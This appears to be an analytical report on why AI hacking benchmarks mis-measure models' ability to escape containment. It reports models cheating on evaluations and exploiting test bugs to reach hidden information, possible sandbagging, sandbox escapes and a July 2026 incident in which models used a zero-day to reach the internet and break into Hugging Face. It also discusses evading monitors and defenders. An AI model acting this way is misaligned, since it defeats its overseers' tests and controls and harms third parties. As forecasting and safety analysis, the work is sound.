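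Contamination is hard to correct for because models differ so much in how well they can answer without the evidence. Kassianik and colleagues also used a public test from 2017 in which the model investigates a break-in by searching a company's records. When they removed the records and all the tools, leaving only the questions, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5%, and Claude Fable 5 14.6%. Some of these answers may have been good guesses rather than memories, but subtracting the same number of points from all three models would be unfair.

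#### Flags without an attack

A grader that checks only the flag gives credit however the model obtained it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The models obtained 1,056 flags. Two AI judges from different developers checked the record of each attempt for an attack on the target before the flag first appeared. Security researchers rechecked a tenth of the verdicts and agreed with about 90% of those.

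| How the model got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| After carrying out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| By working out the answer, with no observable attack | 10.9% |
| With neither kind of support | 16.2% |

The 72.9% is an upper estimate of the share that followed the intended path, because the judges had no reference solutions and accepted any genuine attack. The share varied from 62% to 87% between benchmarks. Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed in the test environment, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one of those 17, the model could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

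Counting only flags obtained through an attack lowers every model's score by 17.4–22.6%, evidently meaning percentage points, since 27% of all the flags drop out. The models lose similar amounts, but their order changes. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. A forecaster could therefore put more trust in the six models' average score, after a correction, than in which of them is best.

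Graders can also pass a model that hasn't done what the task was meant to test. In at least 4.8% of CAISI's records for its version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, a model passed by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

#### Deliberate shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked broke the rules in some of its hacking tests to get a result. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These rates count attempts rather than successes, and AISI reads the records before publishing so that cheating doesn't inflate its scores. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more.

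A single model can still upset a trend. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
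| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the recent pace for software tasks, one doubling every 4.2 months, that is 19 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Marking a shortcut as a failure makes sense in a test of programming, but it is less suited to forecasting escapes, as is ExploitGym's exclusion of other bugs. Some of Sol's shortcuts exploited bugs in the test environment to reach information that METR had hidden, which is closer to breaking containment than the assigned task was.

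### What makes scores too low

#### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train models to refuse some hacking requests and add filters that block others. A test that counts refusals as failures can give a strong model a very low score. On Cybench, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, so Kassianik and colleagues recorded a score of 0%. They tested the three GPT-5.6 models before and after OpenAI verified their account. OpenAI places fewer restrictions on security researchers it has verified.

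| Model | Refusals before verification (of 117) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 72.6% |

Before verification, Sol solved all 11 attempts it did not refuse, so its 9.4% reflects its safeguards rather than its skill. The two sets of runs took place at different times, and other things may have changed at OpenAI, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Luna's score fell between them. But verification is by far the most likely explanation for a rise as large as Sol's.

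Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask for safeguards to be turned off. OpenAI supplied METR with a "railfree" version of Sol, and Scientific American reports that AISI disabled the developers' filters in its July 2026 tests to find the models' maximum capabilities. Scores obtained this way also reflect the conditions in many tests, during which an escape might begin. An estimate for a public product should also account for the safeguards, which make an attempt less likely.

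#### Models that suspect a test

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model sandbagged on a hacking test, its developer could release it with too few safeguards, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns. AISI searched the records of its past tests for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though it found some models that suspected they were being tested and some "soft refusals".

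Suspicion of being tested has since become common in at least one setting. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That evaluation tests behaviour rather than hacking skill, and a model that suspects a test may still do its best. Neither result shows how many points to add back to a hacking score.

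### Which errors spoil a forecast?

If an error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct and the forecast date is wrong by a fixed number of months. If the factor changes from one generation of models to the next, the doubling time is wrong too, and the error in the date grows with the distance to the target.

Suppose two models come out a year apart, and tests with a low token cap put their horizons at one hour and four hours. The horizon appears to double every six months, so it would reach 96 hours about 27 months after the second model's release. With a high cap, the older model's horizon rises to 1.5 hours and the newer one's to 12, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. The horizon now doubles every four months and would reach 96 hours in 12 months. Correcting the starting point to 12 hours but keeping the six-month doubling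 time would give 18 months, so the wrong starting point adds about nine months to the forecast and the wrong doubling time adds six. For a target eight times as long, the first error would stay at about nine months, but the second would double to 12.

Lenient grading probably shifts the whole curve, since Milner and colleagues found similar losses for all six models. But those models came from the same period, and older ones might have lost more or less. A forecaster who knows the size of such a shift can correct for it, and one who doesn't can still use the curve to judge how fast ability is growing.

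Token caps lower scores and also flatten the trend, because recent models gain more from large budgets. Forecasts based on capped scores therefore give dates that are too late. Refusals have the same effect when developers tighten safeguards partway through a series of models. On Cybench, the older GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% and the unverified GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, so a line through those two points would show hacking ability collapsing in 2026. Sandbagging would also flatten the trend if only the strongest models did it, and it would be harder to correct for because the records might not contain an open refusal.

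Contamination is likely to make the slope too steep, which would make forecast dates too early. The puzzles in a public benchmark stay the same while published solutions accumulate, so each new generation of models is more likely to have been trained on them. Contamination could offset the effect of a token cap, but only by chance.

The best protection is to rerun old models whenever the test changes, so that every point on the curve is measured under the same conditions. That isn't always possible. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their follow-up test on prior knowledge because the original model was no longer available.

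## Do the tests show that models can find flaws nobody knew?

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to escapes if the tests measure the wrong skill, even when testers run every model under the same conditions. Most hacking benchmarks contain flaws that someone has already found. A model taking one of these tests therefore has the information that a solution exists, and often roughly what kind, which it would not have when trying to get out of a well-built sandbox.

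Irregular's *FrontierCyber* calls this problem "known-solution contamination". Such tests can still measure real hacking work when a model doesn't remember the answer, but they can't measure the discovery of a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. British officials have a similar doubt about using AI for defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which describes trials in government cyber defence, warns that a high score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. (DSIT is the UK's science and technology ministry.)

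### What a guaranteed solution is worth

Giving up can be a mistake in a puzzle with a planted flaw but sensible in an open search, where there may be no flaw to find. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 5% chance per hour of finding a flaw if one exists. In the puzzle, its chance in the next hour is still 5% after 40 hours without success. Now suppose it is searching a sandbox that has an even chance of containing a usable flaw. After 40 hours without success, the probability that a flaw exists has dropped from 50% to about 11%, and the chance of finding one in the next hour is only about 0.6%.

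Puzzles also give more feedback. AISI arranged the flaws in its earlier ranges into chains, so each completed step was a sign that the model was making progress. For each bug in ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues supplied an input that triggered it, so the models didn't have to work out whether the bug was real. In an open search, a model may read code for days without any sign of whether it is getting closer to a flaw.

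The benchmark ZeroDayBench gives some idea of how much hints help. Its designers moved 22 real, critical flaws into other open-source programs, so that a model could not simply remember where they were. The model must find and repair each flaw, with varying amounts of information about it. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub, a website that collects scores, lists pass rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 12.8% with no hint, 32.9% when told the type of flaw, and 95.7% with full information. Newer models would presumably do better, but the gap is so wide that we can't use a model's score with hints to infer its score without them. Even with no hint, the model had an advantage over one searching a sandbox, because the flaw was certain to be there.

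### Real products with nothing planted

Irregular built the FrontierCyber benchmark to test open search in a repeatable way. Each challenge gives the model a real product, such as a phone, a database or a router, with its normal defences wherever the test set-up allows. Irregular sets the starting position and the objective, such as reading a protected file, but gives the model no advice on where to look. A hidden flag appears only when the model achieves the objective.

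Because the challenges are this realistic, the designers don't know how hard each one is. They estimate the difficulty in advance from factors such as how closely other people have already examined the code and how strong the defences are, sort the challenges into four bands, and check the estimates against what models achieve.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. Some of the solutions used zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in widely used products. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit one of these, in a database system. That is much longer than the longest task in AISI's time-horizon suite. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws before Sol, and its average cost per success was similar or slightly lower.

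Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol on the same version of the benchmark.

| Estimated difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Apart from the Elite band, the difficulty estimates did not predict well what the models would solve. This matters for forecasting because forecasters would have to estimate a sandbox's difficulty in much the same way, without knowing what flaws it contains.

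Sol's score rose from 10% to 15% between the two reports, although the model had not changed. Irregular had changed the set of challenges, and real products also change as their makers release updates. Even an unchanged challenge can become easier, because a flaw that a model had to discover in June may be public by September. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version and at the same time. Astra's score was four times Sol's first score but two and a half times its second, which is the like-for-like comparison.

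The totals also combine two skills, finding new flaws and exploiting known ones. Some challenges use old versions of products with known flaws to test whether a model can exploit them, so Astra's 86 solutions are not 86 zero-days. Irregular says only that Astra found and exploited multiple zero-days that Sol had missed.

One of Sol's solutions, the closest to an escape, used a flaw on the border between known and unknown. Irregular told the model to run code outside a sandbox. The sandbox's developers had published a fix for the flaw 55 minutes before the test began, but had not yet released a version that included it. Sol exploited the flaw and reached the flag five hours after the fix appeared. The new version came out four days later, so even an operator who installed every release immediately would have been exposed until then. But Sol could see the developers' latest code, which a model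 without internet access could not.

Irregular concludes that Astra was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. When Astra broke into part of a common browser, for example, the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a complete attack would also have had to get through. OpenAI's experts did obtain working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two findings are compatible, since failing in one set of tests doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, but Irregular's result suggests that such successes are not yet routine.

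OpenAI also has an internal test of open search, in which a model is given the current release of an open-source project and must produce the most damaging working exploit it can, with a report on how serious the flaw is. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's specialised training. If targeted training improves open search, models could get better at it faster than they improve in general.

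### A hardened network with no planted route

FrontierCyber mostly tests attacks on single products. AISI's Zero Energy range tests whether a model can find its own way through a whole network. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists defences including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond the objective of gaining administrative control of the research section.

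| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in some headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that news reports compared this time with the five months AISI spent building the range, even though building a test is a different task from passing it. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so forecasters can't place Zero Energy on a time-horizon curve.

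Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

#### The caveats

Several conditions made the range easier than a real network of its kind:

- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold.
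- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for attacks and responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they did not work well with the range's virtual machines.
- The systems had only the patches available before September 2026, while Constantin dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November.
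- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

The goal was also narrow, since a model only had to recover one administrator secret. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so a model had fewer ways to break in but also less to search.

Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

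The head start matters less for forecasting escapes than for judging the risk to companies, because a contained model also starts inside its operator's systems. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. The error also shows how escapes can happen without a zero-day. Specialists spent five months designing and securing this network, and a mistake still gave the models unintended access.

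The missing patches are a bigger problem for anyone who wants evidence about zero-days. Zero Energy shows that models can find a route that the designers did not put there, but that route may have depended on flaws that software makers had already fixed, or on weaknesses in how AISI configured the systems.

The missing safeguards would matter most if a user asked a public model to attack a network. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed hacking help and Sol refused 59%. A model that refuses such requests could still try to escape while working on a harmless task.

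### From no successes to every run

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A forecaster with only Sol's results on Zero Energy would have seen nothing but failures, and could not have extrapolated from them to a date for the first success. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its own staff had expected the range to last "a lot longer", and Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026.

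The change in skill may be smaller than it looks. A model that fails twelve times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, and one that succeeds twelve times in a row could have a rate as low as 74%. AISI also says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

When an attack has many steps, a gradual improvement in a model's reliability at each step can also produce a sudden jump in how often it completes the attack. Suppose a route has 20 steps and one mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will finish about 4% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. Testers can anticipate such a jump on a planted route by counting completed steps, as AISI did on The Last Ones, but a range without a planned route has no ready-made list of steps to count.

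The same change of models, from Sol to Astra, raised the share of FrontierCyber challenges solved from 15% to 38%, a large rise but much smaller than the jump from none to all on Zero Energy. An average over 226 varied targets rises more smoothly because a new model gets past some of them and not others. An operator with a single sandbox is in a position more like AISI's with Zero Energy, where the chance of a model breaking that sandbox may go from almost nothing to almost certain while the average ability of models grows steadily.

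Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives another example besides Zero Energy. Success on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, so a forecaster would have had to predict all three.

An operator whose sandbox has held against every current model therefore can't assume it will hold against the next. For Zero Energy, the next generation arrived about two months later. Partial successes would give more warning, and Irregular places markers in its FrontierCyber systems to detect them. For example, it installs a distinctively named app on a phone. If a model that should have no access to the list of apps mentions that name, it has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the flag.

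Testers can also use solving times to measure progress after success rates reach 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of its predecessor's time and at about 40% of the cost. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but testers could time later models on the same range.

### Discoveries outside the tests

Models have also found zero-days in software that people use, but the published counts measure different things. CyberGym reports that agents found 35 zero-days and 17 old patches that had not fully fixed the problem. Some of these came up by accident, when an input meant for a known bug also crashed the latest version of the program. Others came from a separate experiment in which agents searched current code without hints. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, by DARPA's count.

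Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that, according to Anthropic's own security team, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems when told to do so. Exploiting a zero-day is much closer to what an escape requires than causing a crash is.

Counts of flaws can mislead even when every flaw is real. Irregular notes that the faulty code may not run in normal installations, an attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may achieve nothing by itself. A crash is therefore weak evidence that a flaw would help a model escape. FrontierCyber's hidden flags are stronger evidence, because the model gets a flag only by achieving the objective.

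Most counts also leave out the searches that found nothing, as do RAND's records of human exploit writers. FrontierCyber is a partial exception, since it reports that Astra failed on 140 of 226 challenges. Forecasters can calculate a success rate from this, though only for the products Irregular chose and the time it allowed.

People do part of the work in many of these projects. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a programme in which the security company's engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in more than 30 open-source projects, then help the maintainers fix them. The number of flaws found depends on the engineers' skill as well as the model's. But an escape doesn't require some of the work that people do in these projects. A model in a sandbox doesn't have to choose a target or write a report that convinces a maintainer, and a working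 exploit is enough to confirm that a flaw is real.

The number of patches is less direct evidence. According to Martin, the NCSC's head says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But patch totals don't show how many of those flaws a model found, or how much help it had.

Attackers have made much less visible use of new flaws. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said none of the weaknesses involved was new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

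That is weak evidence that the best models can't find new flaws. The NCSC linked the rise partly to cheap models with downloadable weights, and attackers have no reason to spend money on a zero-day while their victims leave old flaws unpatched. A model in a fully patched sandbox would not have the easier option of exploiting an old flaw.

### New flaws or new kinds of flaw?

A previously unknown flaw may be a new instance of a known type, like an unlocked window in a house that nobody had checked, or it may belong to a type that nobody had described before, as when someone first worked out that a lock could be picked. Security researchers catalogue the known types, and most zero-days that people find belong to one of them.

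There is strong evidence that models can find new flaws of known kinds. Sol and Astra both found previously unknown flaws in current products and turned several of them into working exploits. Irregular describes these flaws only in general terms to protect users, but the categories it mentions have all long been known.

Zero Energy is evidence of something in between, a new attack strategy. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level either by producing zero-day exploits or by devising and carrying out a new strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating, particularly on strategy. A strategy can be new even if every flaw it uses is of a familiar type. None of these results shows a model discovering a new type of flaw.

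A model could escape by using an undiscovered flaw of an ordinary type, without finding a new type of flaw. For most sandboxes, the most relevant evidence is therefore about whether models can find new instances of known types.

New types of flaw would matter more for containment that engineers have designed to exclude the known types, for instance by using programming languages that prevent certain errors. A model that is excellent at finding familiar flaws may fail to get through such a barrier. But a model that discovered a new type might be able to use it against many barriers at once, and an operator who relied on several similar barriers would be less safe than expected.

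Forecasters have almost no evidence on whether models can find new types of flaws. Test designers can't plant a type of flaw that nobody has thought of, so only open tests, where models aren't limited to planted flaws, could show a model discovering one. Even then, experts would have to study how the model succeeded, because a captured flag doesn't show whether the model used a known type of flaw or a new one.

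## What do the tests miss about patience and stealth?

The usual ways of scoring a hacking test don't measure patience or stealth, though human intruders depend on both. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw will usually fail many times first, and each failure may alert someone. The attacker therefore has to keep trying over a long period without being noticed.

For its short tasks, AISI gives a model five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each and reports the average success rate. The token limit cuts off slow searches, and a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will almost always score zero, the same as one that never succeeds. A model that sets off every alarm on its way to the flag scores as well as one that sets off none.

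### One success in a thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts don't affect one another, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that every attempt fails. If p is 0.1% and N is 1,000, that chance is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success.

| Chance per attempt | In 5 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
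|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

Testers can learn very little about the lower rows from five attempts. If a model fails all five, its true success rate could still be as high as about 52%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,700 failures in a row. AISI says a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 3,700 runs would cost about $315,000. The same number of runs would cost only about $4,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that is a weaker model.

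Averaging over many tasks hides rare successes. On the 70-task version of AISI's suite, one lucky success adds about 0.3 percentage points to a model's score, too little to notice. That success could matter more for containment than the rest of the score, because a developer may run the model thousands of times.

#### Why the formula can mislead

An average breakout rate of 1% doesn't show whether a model would succeed by trying repeatedly. If the model has a 1% chance against every sandbox, at least one of 1,000 attempts on any of them will almost certainly succeed. But if it breaks out of certain sandboxes every time, one in a hundred, and never breaks out of the others, most operators are safe however often they run it.

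Real results fall in between. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. If Sol had a 28% chance on every scenario, it would solve about nine on average, given five attempts at each. It never solved four of them, so its success rate on the other seven must have averaged about 44%, assuming equal numbers of attempts.

When targets vary like this, the formula overstates what repetition can achieve. It gives an upper limit when the attempts are separate, but an attacker who learns from failure can exceed it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a patient attacker can also study the target and wait for favourable conditions. A model can't do this if its operator wipes the sandbox and the model's notes after every run. Many fresh runs might still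 produce a lucky idea, but they can't replace weeks of accumulated work.

### How models cope with long tasks

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that short tests end before errors can build up or a model can follow a plan into a dead end. Irregular bases its long scenarios on real incidents and keeps them private. In these scenarios, a model has to keep track of its progress, choose between routes on partial evidence and recover from its own mistakes.

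GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the scenarios, although it succeeded about 80% of the time on short tasks in network attack and vulnerability research. Irregular concluded that the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them. Sol did much better, but Irregular found that it still performed worse on tasks that required long-term coherence or quick decisions. GPT-6 Astra then more than doubled Sol's average success rate, so this weakness is shrinking quickly.

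Forecasters could estimate a model's chance of success on a search lasting weeks if they knew how fast success rates fall as tasks get longer. Irregular can't yet tell them, and it describes its own measurement of how errors accumulate as coarse.

Patience also involves deciding when to stop. Most puzzle benchmarks give a model one target at a time, so it never has to choose between continuing and trying elsewhere. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 web puzzles into a single environment and left the agents to find them. Gemini 3 Pro solved the most, with 11. GPT-5.2 went through all 40 targets within its budget but solved only seven.

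The models did not always decide for themselves when to give up. Rani and colleagues capped the steps and spending for each target, and their scaffold abandoned a target after a set number of attempts without a serious finding. These rules make the comparison between models fairer but make it harder to tell how persistent a model would be without them. GPT-5.2 is also several releases behind Astra.

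### Stealth scores have barely moved

Repeated attempts help an attacker only until someone intervenes. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is p / (p + q). With p at 0.1% and q at 1%, that is about 9%. With q at 10%, it is about 1%. If nobody is watching, q is zero and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

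An attacker who is good at avoiding notice has a lower q. Irregular tests this skill with short evasion tasks, in which a model must evade existing security and monitoring tools. The table shows average success rates from three of its assessments.

| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
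| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested again alongside Astra | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Sol's scores on the short tasks differ by four to six points between the two assessments, so gaps of that size between models mean little. From GPT-5.2-Codex to Astra, the scores for network attack and vulnerability research rose by about 20 points and the score for long scenarios rose from zero to 59%, but the evasion score rose by only three points.

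Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It had perfect averages in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Sol solved all 22 at least once in its first assessment, with nearly the same evasion average. The difference could be due to chance or to changes in the tasks, but two models with the same average may not gain equally from repeated attempts.

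If evasion is lagging, total hacking scores overstate the threat to a closely watched sandbox. But the 22 tasks are split across three categories, so only a few test evasion, and flat scores can still jump suddenly, as they did on Zero Energy.

The evasion score also can't simply be used as the chance that nobody stops an escape. The tasks use ordinary security tools, whereas an AI developer may have another model read the agent's commands and reasoning as it works. A model that is poor at hiding from one kind of monitoring could still be good at hiding from the other.

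### Ranges without defenders

In most tests, a model faces no consequences for being easy to detect. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI acknowledges that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for actions that would trigger alerts, so it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI had known about the problem since at least February 2025. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk given that month (Ghanem, 2025), said that capture-the-flag tests represent defensive monitoring poorly, among other weaknesses, and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated protection but no responders, as Zorz notes.

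CyScenarioBench is a partial exception, because Irregular includes monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees whose caution varies with their role. Astra therefore scored its 59% against some opposition. Irregular concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce how real defenders behave.

#### Adding AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first without AI defenders and then with defenders that could strengthen the machines' security, watch for intrusions and respond.

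| Network | Attacker alone | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags captured | None, with the best defensive arrangement |
| 30 machines | All flags captured | None, with the best defensive arrangement |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines taken over | None |
| Company scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken over | 45% fewer, and progress three times slower |

These very large effects suggest that success rates on undefended ranges are a poor guide to success rates on defended ones. But the results don't show how much of the effect came from noticing the attacker, because the defenders also fixed weaknesses, which would stop even a perfectly stealthy intruder. In one arrangement, a single defender had full control of every machine from the start, an advantage that few real security teams have.

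Runs on the first two networks also lasted only 60 minutes. A defender that only delayed the attacker for an hour would have had a perfect result, so we can learn little from these runs about an attacker that keeps trying for a week. In the company scenario, which had no such limit, the attacker still took over about six machines.

Detecting an attacker was not enough to stop it, either. In the company scenario, a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder ten times faster than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did. But it still lost 11 of the 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender, partly because it locked itself out.

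Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect such ranges to remain useful for longer than static ones because attackers and defenders will improve together. That would keep the test from saturating, but it is a drawback for forecasting. If both sides improve at the same rate, the score stays flat however dangerous the attacker has become. To measure a trend in attack skill, testers would have to keep an old defender and run each new attacker against it.

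### How long real intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures on stealth come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. It measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs under false pretences. Intruders using one family of malware stayed for nearly 400 days.

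The median hides a wide spread, which Zhang sets out from Mandiant's data:

| Time before detection | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 42% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20% |
| 31 days to six months | 27% |
| Six months to a year | 6% |
| More than a year | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days. The median intrusion lasted about eight times as long, and the median espionage case almost 70 times as long.

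These ratios exaggerate the difference in effort, because dwell time includes weeks when the intruder may do nothing. But dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, so it leaves out the search for a way in. Mandiant can also count only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the longest ones are probably underrepresented. In 48% of the cases, the victims first heard about the intrusion from someone outside the organisation.

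An intruder who stays for four months has to avoid notice while administrators install updates, replace machines and read logs. A test that ends after two days, on a network that nobody else uses, can't show whether a model could do this.

### Does an escape need stealth?

A model could get out of a sandbox long before a typical company would notice an intruder. In one of Irregular's tests, Sol broke out of a sandboxed program about four hours after the test began. Most of Mandiant's clients take more than a week to detect an intruder.

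A model doesn't need to hide if nobody is watching its run as it happens. AISI did not learn that agents under test had acted against real people until its security team noticed unusual data transfers in July 2026. The agents' activity was noisy enough to detect, but AISI detected it too late to prevent it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them.

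Stealth matters more after a model escapes than during the escape. To stay on the internet or copy itself elsewhere, the model has to avoid notice for much longer. Forecasters therefore need to account for stealth when predicting lasting loss of control, though they can often ignore it when predicting escapes.

The tests leave out defenders and limit the model's effort, and which of these distorts the scores more depends on how the operator runs and monitors the model. If a developer runs a model thousands of times and reads the logs later, the lack of defenders is realistic, and the limits on effort make published scores understate the risk. If monitors can stop a run within minutes, the same scores probably overstate the risk, provided the monitors also work on a model that is trying to avoid them.

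## What happened when models met real containment, and did the forecasts see it coming?

In 2026, models got past real barriers as well as simulated ones. At least once, they exploited a flaw nobody knew about, which is the event the forecasts are meant to predict.

Models had already escaped sandboxes in controlled tests when told to. Marchand and colleagues found that leading models could escape containers, a common kind of sandbox, when these had known flaws or setup mistakes, and that Claude Mythos Preview later completed every task in the benchmark at least once. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a sandboxed runtime through a flaw for which the developers had written a fix but not yet released it. Anthropic has disclosed that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, and rates the case as low severity.

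### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real bugs. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they used a zero-day to get it and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

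| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent gains unintended internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, repairs the affected software and resumes testing; agents regain internet access on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
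| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent |
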